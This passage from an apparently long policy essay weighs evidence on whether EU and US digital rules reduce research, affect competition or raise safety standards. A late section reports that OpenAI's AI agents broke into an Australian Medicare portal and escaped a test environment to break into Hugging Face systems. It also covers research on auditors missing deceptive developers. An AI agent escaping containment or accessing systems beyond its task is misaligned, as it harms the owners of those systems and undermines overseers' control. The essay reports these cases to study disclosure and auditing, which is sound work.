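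Tomić and Dragičević add that the gap widened gradually, from 0.82 points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, and did not widen faster when any of the three packages arrived, but their own averages contradict this.

| Research spending as a share of GDP | EU | United States | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 1.98% | 2.78% | 0.80 |
| 2019–2022 | 2.19% | 3.41% | 1.22 |

The gap was no wider in 2015–2017 than in 2005, so practically all of the widening came later, when firms were preparing for the GDPR and then subject to it. This timing is weak evidence that the law caused the widening, because American research intensity rose by 0.63 points between the two periods, three times as much as Europe's, and a European privacy law is unlikely to have caused the American rise.

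Figures for digital companies alone are more useful. From 2010 to 2022, European software and information services firms spent between 15% and 18% as much on research as American ones, with no visible break in 2018. This is decent evidence against a collapse in European research spending, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because a drop from 18% to 15% would mean that European spending had fallen by a sixth relative to American spending.

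### Counting every rule at once

The opposite case starts from the total amount of regulation. The economists Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto estimated in 2020 that the build-up of federal regulation had slowed American growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. Their model implies that if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, the economy would have been about 25%, or roughly $4 trillion, larger by 2012.

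The study measures regulation with RegData, a project that uses software to count restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and to estimate which industries each passage concerns. It puts the counts into a model of economic growth in which rules change how much each industry invests, and a small yearly loss of investment compounds over three decades.

In *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, including McLaughlin (2026), repeat the estimate and explain why the total might matter more than any one rule. A new rule can look cheap by itself, but a company has to follow all the rules together, including their exceptions and cross-references. They compare the result to technical debt, the growing cost of maintaining software that programmers have patched many times and never rewritten. This is a fair objection to research on single laws, because a study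 of the GDPR alone would miss the cost of working out how it fits with the AI Act.

The 0.8-point estimate is much less certain than the idea behind it. After President Trump's economic advisers made it the main number in a report on deregulation, the economist Menzie Chinn criticised an earlier draft of the research in Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*. Chinn warned that estimates from this kind of model can depend heavily on the model's assumptions and where the calculation starts. In several industries, the model implied that investment would have been lower with less regulation. Actual GDP also stayed within the model's 90% range for an economy without the extra rules until 2008, 28 years into the simulation. GDP fell out of that range in a year of severe recession, which suggested to Chinn that the model had failed to capture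 the downturn.

Word counts are also a crude measure of regulation. A product ban and a requirement to file a form can each add one "must" to the count, and the 2005 exemption for oil and gas companies raised the count even though it loosened the rules. GDP also leaves out much of the benefit that rules are meant to provide, such as cleaner air.

Evidence from Canada avoids some of these problems. British Columbia began to limit its total number of rules in 2001, and Coffey and McLaughlin (2022), in *Regulation and Economic Growth*, found that its growth rate then rose by about 25% relative to other provinces, which would turn 2% annual growth into 2.5%. But the province had just had a decade of poor growth, so some recovery was likely anyway, and its new government cut income taxes in the same year. McLaughlin and Wong (2024) tried to isolate changes in regulation that growth had not caused,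 and also found that more regulation reduced growth.

These findings do not explain why Europe trails the United States. The 0.8-point estimate is for the United States, which pulled further ahead of Europe in research even as it added those rules. Regulation could account for the gap only if the stock of rules had grown faster in Europe or done more harm there, and these studies tested neither possibility.

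### Bradford's four causes

The first weakness that Bradford blames for Europe's lag is the lack of a single digital market. A company expanding across the EU faces 24 official languages and different tax procedures, consumer laws and media rules. In 2015, only 4% of the digital services used in the EU came from another member state. One founder told Forbes that a ticketing company that starts in Denmark has a home market half the size of London.

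European start-ups also have trouble raising large sums. They can usually find early money, but the ratio of European to American venture funding falls by about half in the late rounds, which pay for rapid growth. Public pension funds supplied 27% of the money raised by leading venture firms in a worldwide survey, but European rules largely keep pension funds out of such investments.

Bankruptcy law matters because founders often borrow in their own names before any investor will back them. In much of Europe, a founder whose company fails stays in debt longer and loses more personal property than one in the United States. Bradford concedes that research on the effect is mixed, and the country rankings don't fit the argument well. By the OECD's measure, failure costs founders least in the United States, Canada and Turkey. Sweden is among the countries where it costs them most, yet it produced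 Spotify, one of Europe's few global technology companies.

The last cause is migration. A 2018 study found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups. Another study found that 60% of leading AI researchers worked in the United States and 11% in Europe. Of those in the United States, 18% had earned their first degree in Europe. Tomić and Dragičević dispute that there is a brain drain because, in 2022, European applicants filed about 98 AI patents with inventors in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 with inventors in Europe. But patent records list an inventor's current address. A French researcher who has moved to California counts as American, so these figures don't measure the migration Bradford describes.

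Bradford accepts that the four causes are hard to weigh against each other, and does not estimate how much of the gap each explains. The causes also overlap with regulation more than the argument suggests. Differences between national laws help to divide the single market, and the limits on pension funds are themselves regulation. American venture capital grew rapidly after the government loosened pension rules in the late 1970s. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, lists fragmented and sometimes low-quality regulation alongside the incomplete single market as limits on Europe's digital firms.

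Bradford replies that EU-wide laws such as the GDPR reduce this problem, since the alternative would be 27 national privacy laws. This argument is persuasive for privacy, which member states would have regulated anyway, but less so for duties that few of them would have introduced alone. Even for the GDPR, the benefit depends on national authorities applying it consistently.

### How large the effect would have to be

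Europe spends 2.22% of GDP on research and the United States spends 3.55%, so regulation would explain the whole gap only if it had cut European research by 37%. The only estimate that large is Koski's, which covers only drug companies and is probably much too high.

| If rules had cut EU research by | The EU would otherwise spend | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.34% of GDP | 9% |
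| 10% | 2.47% of GDP | 19% |
| 37% | 3.55% of GDP | 100% |

National comparisons therefore show that recent digital laws did not create Europe's lag or make its total research spending collapse. They cannot show whether the laws reduced that spending by 5% or 10%, because the other differences between the two economies are large enough to hide such a loss. A loss of that size would still matter, since 10% of the EU's research spending is roughly €40 billion a year.

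## Whether rules help or hurt competition

National totals don't show which firms do the research. A rule could leave total spending unchanged while moving customers from young firms to established ones, or the reverse. Critics of regulation argue that fixed compliance costs protect incumbents from new entrants. Supporters reply that rules can force incumbents to open their products to rivals.

People who disagree about whether rules help or hurt competition often have different rules in mind. The GDPR applies to almost every firm, while the DMA applies only to a few dominant platforms, so evidence about one kind of rule is a poor guide to the effects of the other.

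### Fewer suppliers per website

After the GDPR took effect, websites briefly cut their use of outside vendors, many of which receive visitors' personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 as if from France and recorded which vendors each site used.

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four firms has an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly has an index of 10,000. If every vendor lost 15% of its customers, market shares and the index would stay the same. The index rises only if large vendors keep a higher percentage of their customers than small ones do.

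| | Before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per site | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Within a week, the average site had dropped about two vendors, and concentration had risen by 17%. About three-quarters of the drop in vendors came within two days of the deadline, which makes causes other than the law unlikely. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell by 6%. Overall concentration rose by similar amounts at sites with and without a tool for requesting consent, so websites' own choices probably mattered more than users' refusals.

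An index of 171 is still very low. At the time, American regulators considered a market highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500, and looked closely at mergers that added about 100 points. But the 171 comes from counting every kind of web tool as one market. Among tools that measure audiences, where Google was already dominant, the index rose by 239 points to 4,355.

Most of the change had reversed by the end of the year. Advertising was the main exception, with 6% fewer vendors per site and 6% more concentration than before the law. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year, so a return to the old level may still have left it slightly below where it would otherwise have been. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020. If websites brought small vendors back because nobody was checking, stricter enforcement could bring the concentration back.

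The Marketing Science Institute and a privacy programme at George Mason University funded the study. It has no data on prices or research, so it can't show whether the small vendors that lost customers also stopped developing products. Its findings do suggest a risk for AI start-ups. If a law makes a hospital responsible for the AI it buys, the hospital may choose the best-known developer just to be safe.

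### Profits at small and large firms

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked at profits instead of market shares. They used accounts from 276,638 patent-holding firms outside the EU and measured exposure to the GDPR by the share of output that each industry in each country sold to European consumers. Among information and communications firms, profits fell by 2.1% for each standard deviation of extra exposure. Sales did not change, which points to higher costs rather than lost customers.

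The effect was no longer statistically significant from 2019 onward. Most of the extra spending was also recorded as non-recurring expenses, so the GDPR seems to have imposed a largely one-off cost, though each new firm still has to pay it.

Frey and Presidente's results by firm size are mixed, although they state in their abstract that smaller companies bore the main burden. When they measured size by sales, small and large firms fared alike. When they used staff numbers, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater at small firms. When they used assets, the loss was statistically significant at small firms but not at large ones, which does not by itself show that the two losses differ. They advise caution because their database contains too few small firms.

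The results of this research also differ between versions, which matters when quoting it. The working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an 8% fall in profits across all exposed firms and nearly double that at small technology companies. In the published version, the effect across all industries is not significant. Citi, a large bank, funded the research.

*Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, by Koski and Valmari, gives the small-firm argument more support. In the law's first year, profit margins grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less at data-intensive European companies than at American ones, and small and medium-sized companies did worst. But the data stop in 2018, so they can't show whether small firms caught up.

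### Firms that already have data

A privacy law can favour incumbents even if compliance costs nothing, because an established firm has its own customers' data and a newcomer may have to buy some. Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet (2021), in *Privacy Laws and Value of Personal Data*, tested this with California's consumer privacy law, which lets people stop companies from selling their data. They studied 11,436 firms that make apps for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and used the amount of customer feedback per app as a stand-in for a firm's own data. After the law, listed companies with plenty of feedback rose 18% in market value and had higher operating margins.

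The next draft, *Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data* (Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet, 2022), reports a different main result. Voice-app firms as a group had a 1.59% lower return on assets than other firms in their industries, and the reduction was up to 2.87% for those with few reviews or low ratings.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first draft compared voice-app firms with one another and the second compared them with firms that had no voice apps. If a company's profit falls by €1 million while its rivals' profits fall by €5 million each, it has gained on them but still earns less than before. The safest reading is that the law hurt firms without much data of their own, and that any gain for the others was only relative to those firms. Customer reviews are a doubtful measure of how much data a firm has, since a good app attracts both reviews and profits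 whatever the law. Neither draft's acknowledgements name a funder.

In the second draft's model, a law that makes it more expensive to trade data does the most harm to firms that depend on data but have few customers, while a law that limits what firms can collect from their own customers hurts large and small data-dependent firms about equally. A ban on selling data would therefore protect incumbents more than a limit on collecting it. This difference should matter much more to AI firms that need personal records than to those that train on public text.

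### Making banks share their records

Open banking rules promote trade in data by letting customers share their bank records with other banks and with fintechs, young firms that offer financial services through software. Columbia Business School reports that 49 of 168 countries examined had such policies and 31 were discussing them.

Babina, Buchak and Gornall (2022), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, found that venture investment in fintechs rose by 50% after a country adopted open banking. More comprehensive policies had larger effects, as one would expect if the policies caused the increase. However, a later version by Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) found that countries were more likely to adopt open banking if consumers already trusted fintechs. Investors may have favoured those countries anyway, so the 50% figure could overstate the effect of the policies.

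British records provide more direct evidence. Consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and small businesses used it to start borrowing from fintechs. According to the Bank of England's listing of the paper, two of the economists on the later version worked at the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, so officials with an interest in the policy helped to assess it.

Some customers can lose when others share their records with lenders. Suppose 80 of 100 borrowers are safe, with a 2% chance of default, and 20 are risky, with a 20% chance. A lender that can't tell them apart expects 5.6% to default and charges everyone the same interest rate. Now suppose 70 of the safe borrowers share their records and get a cheaper loan. The expected default rate among the remaining 30 is 14%, so the ten safe borrowers who don't share because they value their privacy must pay a rate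 meant for much riskier people. In Babina and colleagues' model, higher prices for such customers offset part of the gain from competition in lending, whereas everyone gains when fintechs use the data for advice.

These venture funding results are good evidence that a rule can bring new companies into a market, though they don't measure research. The rule applied to data that every bank holds and that competitors can use immediately. A law requiring AI developers to share users' chat histories might help competitors far less.

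### Choosing a browser

Since March 2024, the DMA has required Apple and Google to show Europeans a screen for choosing a browser. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others. Starting 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox had 113% more daily users on Apple devices than it would have had without the rule, and 12% more on Android.

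Most of that difference probably comes from how the two companies applied the rule. Apple showed the screen to existing users, later removed the "Not Now" button, and put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Google showed it mainly on new or reset phones and usually left Chrome in its place.

Akesson and colleagues estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw the screen. In a survey they use, 36% of people planned to buy a phone within a year. If only those people saw the screen, the 12% increase implies an effect on them of 12/0.36, or about 33%. If Samsung phones, about half the market, also never showed it, the effect was about 68%. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because the 12% covers a period that began 15 months after the rule. By then, more than a year's worth of new phones had reached customers.

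Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers. The data cover only Firefox, so they can't show whether its new users came from Safari or from another small browser. Figures that Reuters collected from six companies suggest a wider move away from Safari and Chrome (Euronews, 2026). Firefox also started small, with an average of about 870,000 Apple devices a day in the whole EU from 2022 to 2025, so a doubling hardly threatens Apple. *How is the DMA reshaping Big Tech's grip on the internet?* (Kiorri and Yilmaz, 2026) reports that German daily users "rose to 99 percent", which can't be a market share and is presumably a garbled growth rate.

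Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, is sceptical of choice screens in general. The EU made Microsoft offer one in 2010, and competition experts assumed for more than a decade that it had worked. Vasquez Duque argues that people have also misread a study of Google's earlier Android screen as evidence that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share. The Firefox result doesn't refute that argument, because a small rival can double in size while the leader barely shrinks.

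### Maps, app stores and commissions

A rule can inconvenience users without helping competitors, as happened with Google Maps. In January 2024 Google stopped showing Europeans a clickable map and a direct link to Google Maps in its search results. In *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, Pape and Rossi (2026) compared EU countries with others and found that searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% as people looked for the link they had lost. Total visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, and neither Bing Maps nor other rivals gained. The change removed a shortcut but, unlike a browser choice screen, did not show people any alternatives.

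The European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026) assesses the law favourably after two years, though the Commission both proposed and enforces it. According to PocketGamer.biz's *EU's Digital Markets Act has "not yet reached its full potential"*, the review found that rival app stores now operate on phones that used to exclude them, and that device makers have better access to the main operating systems. These changes give businesses new opportunities, but showing their effect would require evidence of sales or new products. The benefits must also be weighed against products that companies have held back from the EU.

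In a study Apple paid for, *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?*, Choi (2025) found that developers who took Apple's new European terms typically paid about 10 percentage points less in commission, but kept their prices the same or raised them more than 90% of the time. heise online's *Study: DMA brings no cheaper app prices for users* reports that 86% of the developers who benefited were outside the EU.

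Unchanged prices roughly match economic theory. An extra copy of an app costs its developer almost nothing, so the developer earns (1 − t) × p × q, where t is the commission rate, p the price and q the number of copies sold at that price. The commission takes the same share at every price, so it doesn't change which price earns the most. If the rate falls from 30% to 20%, a developer keeps €8 of a €10 sale instead of €7, or 14% more. This could be better for research than a price cut, since a young firm without much cash could spend the extra euro on its next product, but the study doesn't show whether any did.

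Businesses that depend on search traffic may see larger effects later. Copenhagen Economics' *Playing Favourites?* (2026) notes that the Commission has fined Google under the DMA over the design of its results page. The experience with maps suggests that a new design may not send visitors to competitors.

### When competition leads to more research

More competition can either increase or reduce research. Suppose two firms have equally good products and earn €10 million each, and a breakthrough would raise the winner's profit to €30 million, a gain of €20 million. If fiercer competition cuts their current profits to €2 million each, the gain rises to €28 million, so both have more reason to invest. A third firm that lags behind and earns nothing has less reason to invest, because catching up would now bring it €2 million instead of €10 million. Aghion, Bloom and others found in a 2005 paper,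 cited by Meyers and de Streel, that the balance of these effects produces an inverted U, with innovation highest at a moderate level of competition. Opening a market should therefore help most where a secure incumbent has little reason to improve, but it could reduce research where profits are already thin.

### Exempting small firms

Mert Demirer, one of the economists behind the cloud-storage study, suggests in an MIT Sloan article that lawmakers consider exempting firms by size, since the GDPR seems to have raised the cost of data most for small ones. Demirer also suggests aiming the rules at the most sensitive data. A regional maker of small parts, for example, holds very different information about people than a national telephone company does.

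The American payroll data suggest that exemptions lower small firms' costs, although some firms then stay below the threshold. In the study of web vendors, however, the websites that dropped small vendors were themselves liable for what happened to their visitors' data. Exempting the vendors would not have removed that liability and might have made the vendors look riskier. Similarly, if a law exempts the dental-software firm from an AI audit, a hospital chain that has to answer for its suppliers may demand the audit anyway or buy from a larger company that has one.

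Exemptions should work better when the duty concerns only the firm and the regulator, such as filing a yearly report. For duties that pass along a supply chain, a cheap certificate that customers trust would probably help a small firm more than an exemption.

### What incumbents ask for

If regulation shields incumbents from competition, we would expect them to lobby for it sometimes. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. Small developers would have been exempt until their models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's, which is when a barrier would matter most. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but that law is harder to describe as a shield because its strictest requirements don't apply to smaller developers.

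At least as much evidence points in the other direction. By 2025 OpenAI and Google were objecting to state AI laws, and Apple wants the DMA repealed. Frey and Presidente report that Facebook doubled its EU lobbying budget in 2017, the year before the GDPR applied, and that Google, Facebook and Apple each eventually spent more than €3.5 million a year. Those budgets show that the companies cared about EU rules, but they don't show what the companies asked for.

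A large company's opposition to a rule doesn't prove that the rule helps its rivals, either. The California study suggests that a law can cost an incumbent money and still leave it further ahead. The company may well oppose such a law because it would rather keep the money than gain the larger lead.

Meyers and de Streel propose comparing what large and small firms want, and being especially suspicious when large incumbents call for deregulation and younger firms oppose it. Their corporate sponsors, Amazon, Microsoft and Booking.com, are all gatekeepers under the DMA, so this advice was hardly in the sponsors' interest. The DMA fits the pattern they warn about fairly well, since Apple wants it repealed and Mozilla credits it with Firefox's growth in Europe. AI laws don't fit neatly, because large developers disagree about them and some of the evidence on founders' views comes from surveys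 backed by large companies' trade associations.

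## Whether rules raise the floor on safety

A firm that spends money on something its customers cannot see can be at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. Supporters of regulation argue that safety is often like this, and that a minimum standard for all firms lets each one pay for safety without that disadvantage.

### Why a firm may not spend on safety alone

Suppose the dental-software firm and a rival of the same size both store patients' records, and no law makes them test their security. Without testing, each would earn €100,000 a year, and testing costs €10,000. An untested program has a 1% chance of a leak that would do €4 million of damage to patients, so the expected harm is €40,000, none of which falls on the firm.

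Two firms sell software to dentists, who can't tell which program is secure. Testing therefore wins a firm no customers, and it delays new versions. If only one firm tests, it loses €15,000 of profit to the other. A leak at either firm would make dentists wary of both, so each untested program on the market costs each firm an expected €8,000.

| Thousand euros a year | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
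|---|---|---|
| Dental firm tests | Each firm earns 90; patients lose 0 | Dental firm earns 67, rival 107; patients lose 40 |
| Dental firm does not test | Dental firm earns 107, rival 67; patients lose 40 | Each firm earns 84; patients lose 80 |

The dental firm earns €17,000 more by not testing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither tests and each earns €84,000. If a law made both test, each would earn €90,000 and patients would avoid an expected loss of €80,000. Both firms could therefore sensibly support such a law.

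The firms support the law only because a leak at one also damages the other. Without that damage, each would earn €100,000 if neither tested and €90,000 if both did, so they would oppose the law. The law would still save patients €80,000 and cost the firms €20,000 in total. An industry's opposition is therefore poor evidence that a safety rule is bad.

The argument also assumes that the required tests work, that they cost less than the harm they prevent, and that the government enforces the law. A firm that secretly skips the tests still gains €17,000. If inspectors catch one such firm in ten, the fine has to exceed €170,000 to make skipping unprofitable.

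### Online tracking after the GDPR

Companies' tracking of people across websites fell sharply when the GDPR took effect, but Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that it largely recovered over the next 6 to 18 months. In one study they cite, the average number of third-party cookies, small files that outside companies use to recognise a visitor, fell from about 87 to about 32 on European news and media sites, then rose to about 58. The rise reversed only about half of the fall and left a third fewer cookies than before.

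Tracking was growing elsewhere, so even a full return to the old level would not prove that the law had failed. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, used difference-in-differences to allow for this growth. They followed 294 online publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with those that were not. The number of trackers rose in both groups, but by less under the GDPR. The law left publishers with about four fewer trackers each than they would otherwise have had, a 14.8% reduction, which implies roughly 23 instead of 27.

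The effect was strongest for the trackers that most threaten privacy, those that collect and share personal data. Advertising trackers changed little, and trackers that analyse how visitors use a site fell only slightly. This is a measured gain over 19 months in the privacy the law was meant to protect. It does not show how many people the law saved from harms such as the misuse of their data.

The comparison group may have biased the estimate in either direction. Martin and von Grafenstein object to a similar finding because non-European sites started with fewer trackers and were already adding them faster by January 2018. Those sites may have been catching up, which would exaggerate the law's effect. But Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites for audiences outside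 the EU cut their connections to technology providers. If Miller and colleagues' comparison sites did the same, the true effect was larger than their estimate.

### New York's missing hiring audits

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether the tool favours applicants of one race or sex. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

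For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results are less reliable for low-paid work.

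The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies with identical software can reach different conclusions. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

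Publishing an audit can also be risky. American regulators often treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest. The New York law doesn't require employers to reach 80%, but an employer that publishes a lower figure gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 80%, and that some clients had paid for an audit and kept it private.

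Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for not complying, while a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer that publishes an unfavourable audit therefore bears a cost avoided by competitors that don't publish theirs, much like the dental firm that tests alone.

Enforcement did little to change this. The city relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study. State auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

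Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so that women's selection rate is 84% of men's. If another 20 rejected applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the true figure is 70%.

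Neither study could show whether discrimination in hiring had fallen. The clearest lesson is about the law's design, which let employers decide for themselves whether it covered them and exposed those that complied to a legal risk that the others did not face.

### Whether privacy law made people trust foreign apps

A safety rule could help firms sell new products if it reassured customers. Lee, Raghu, Shi and a fourth researcher (2025) looked for this effect in *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market*. They recorded the 30 most popular free apps on Apple's App Store in each of 155 countries from March 2017 to April 2019, and identified where each app's publisher was headquartered.

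In the countries the GDPR covers, the average chart had 9.4 European apps and 18.5 foreign ones before the law, and 7.7 and 20.5 afterwards. Using other countries as a comparison, the four researchers attribute a shift of about 7% of the places, or two apps in 30, to the law. Thunderbird's *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade* (2024), a summary by one of the four, estimates that the shift was worth about $62 million a year in revenue. It attributes the shift to a "reassurance effect", in which Europeans became more willing to try foreign apps because the same privacy law now protected them.

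The evidence that the shift happened is fairly strong. The shift did not begin before May 2018, and it remained when the researchers left out American and Chinese apps. The evidence that trust caused it is weaker, because they had no data on what users thought. They inferred that trust was the cause because the shift was largest in types of app that need more data and in countries where people worry most about privacy.

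The estimated effect was smaller for paid apps, which tend to raise fewer privacy concerns than free ones. But that comparison used 50 countries instead of 155, and foreign apps gained almost as much on the paid charts as on the free ones.

Another possibility is that European developers followed the law more strictly, which made their apps less attractive. The researchers argue against this because European apps did no worse outside the EU. Their test would miss the problem if developers had changed only the version they offered to Europeans, for example by adding consent screens. Martin and von Grafenstein searched for research on the GDPR and trust and found only one empirical paper that tested whether the law had increased trust, and the result was negative. They add that people routinely use services from companies they say they don't trust.

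Even if the reassurance effect is real, it would benefit European users but not Europe's app industry, because it helped foreign developers win users from European developers.

### What disclosure has revealed about frontier AI

Developers of frontier models know far more than anyone else about how those models fail. In September 2026, OpenAI published six more cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved. These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

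By mid-October the total had reached 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the newest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government may have been responsible for some of the delay, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

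Disclosure laws can miss serious incidents. When OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, California's SB 53 did not require a report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

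Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could examine only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access an auditor needs. In one experiment, they built 1,500 small models and simulated developers that sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the models' internal layers was decisive for detecting these false answers. For measuring a model's bias between two groups, more queries and computing power mattered more than internal access. The models in both experiments were tiny compared with frontier systems, so the results can't show exactly what access an auditor of those systems would need. But they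 suggest that a deceptive developer could satisfy an auditor who sees only its model's answers.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers of published safety reports usually can't tell under what conditions a developer ran a test or whether it withheld bad results, and that some details have to stay secret for good reasons. They propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, and rank audits by four levels of assurance. The two highest, which would rely least on a company's word, are not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models or insure AI companies, which would gain work from such a system.

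Confidential access can change an outside reviewer's view of a company's safety measures. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or safety training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples omitted from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

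This record gives some support to voluntary standards. OpenAI published incidents under its own framework, and an outside organisation publicly criticised Anthropic's report. But the companies largely controlled what outsiders saw, and they can withdraw voluntary promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a statement described in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The payoff table predicts that such promises will be hard to keep, because a developer that pauses alone loses ground to the others, but the decision alone does not show that competition was the reason. A law that only required developers to publish their policies would not have prevented Anthropic's decision.

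### Liability, insurance and reputation

Critics of safety rules reply that courts, insurers and customers can discipline careless firms at lower cost. In the payoff table, liability could lead both firms to test without a regulator. If patients could recover all their losses from the firm that leaked their records, a firm that skipped the tests would gain €17,000 but expect to pay €40,000 in damages. Each firm could also choose the cheapest method that worked. Both would still test if patients recovered half of their losses, but not if they recovered a third.

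Liability works less well when the harm would cost more than the firm is worth. A leak would cost patients €4 million, but if the dental firm's assets are worth €1 million, it can't lose more than that. Its expected cost from a 1% chance of a leak falls to €10,000, and skipping the tests saves it money again. The same problem would arise with an AI system that could cause a disaster costing more than its developer is worth. Patients also can't sue successfully if they never learn that their records leaked, or can't prove which company leaked them.

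Insurance could solve part of this problem. An insurer that can afford to pay €4 million has a reason to inspect the dental firm's security and charge more for an untested program. But the firm may not buy enough cover unless a law or a customer requires it. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. If governments agree, developers will have to look for specialised cover or do without.

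Reputation depends on people hearing about failures soon enough to act on them. Australians could not hold the Medicare breach against OpenAI until the government learned of it, about three months later. In the payoff table, the firm that leaks records also damages its rival's reputation, so it bears only part of the loss.

Some evidence suggests that liability can replace a safety review. Simple medical devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them and their makers lost protection from lawsuits. But liability may not always burden research less than a review does. Patents on medical implants fell 35% after a potential extension of liability.

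The threat of lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. In New York it gave employers a reason to keep unfavourable audits private. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting good-faith auditing and safety research from legal action, as long as auditors follow established practice. Liability therefore seems best suited to harm that victims notice and firms can afford to pay for. A common minimum standard can add more where victims don't notice the harm and firms can't afford to pay for it, if someone can check whether firms meet the standard.

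### Why research spending cannot settle the question

Suppose a law makes both dental firms test their security, and each pays for it by cutting €10,000 from its research. A study of research spending would correctly report a loss of €20,000, however many leaks the tests prevented.

Judging the law also requires an estimate of the harm it prevents. In the example, that is €112,000: €80,000 for patients and €32,000 for the firms, because leaks would no longer put off their customers. The value of the lost research matters too, because research often benefits people outside the firm that pays for it. If each euro of research would have brought society €2 in benefits, the loss is €40,000 and the law is worth having. If each euro would have brought €6, the loss is €120,000 and the law does more harm than good.

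A rule can also waste money without affecting research. The New York law probably had little effect on anyone's research budget, but nobody has shown that it made hiring fairer.

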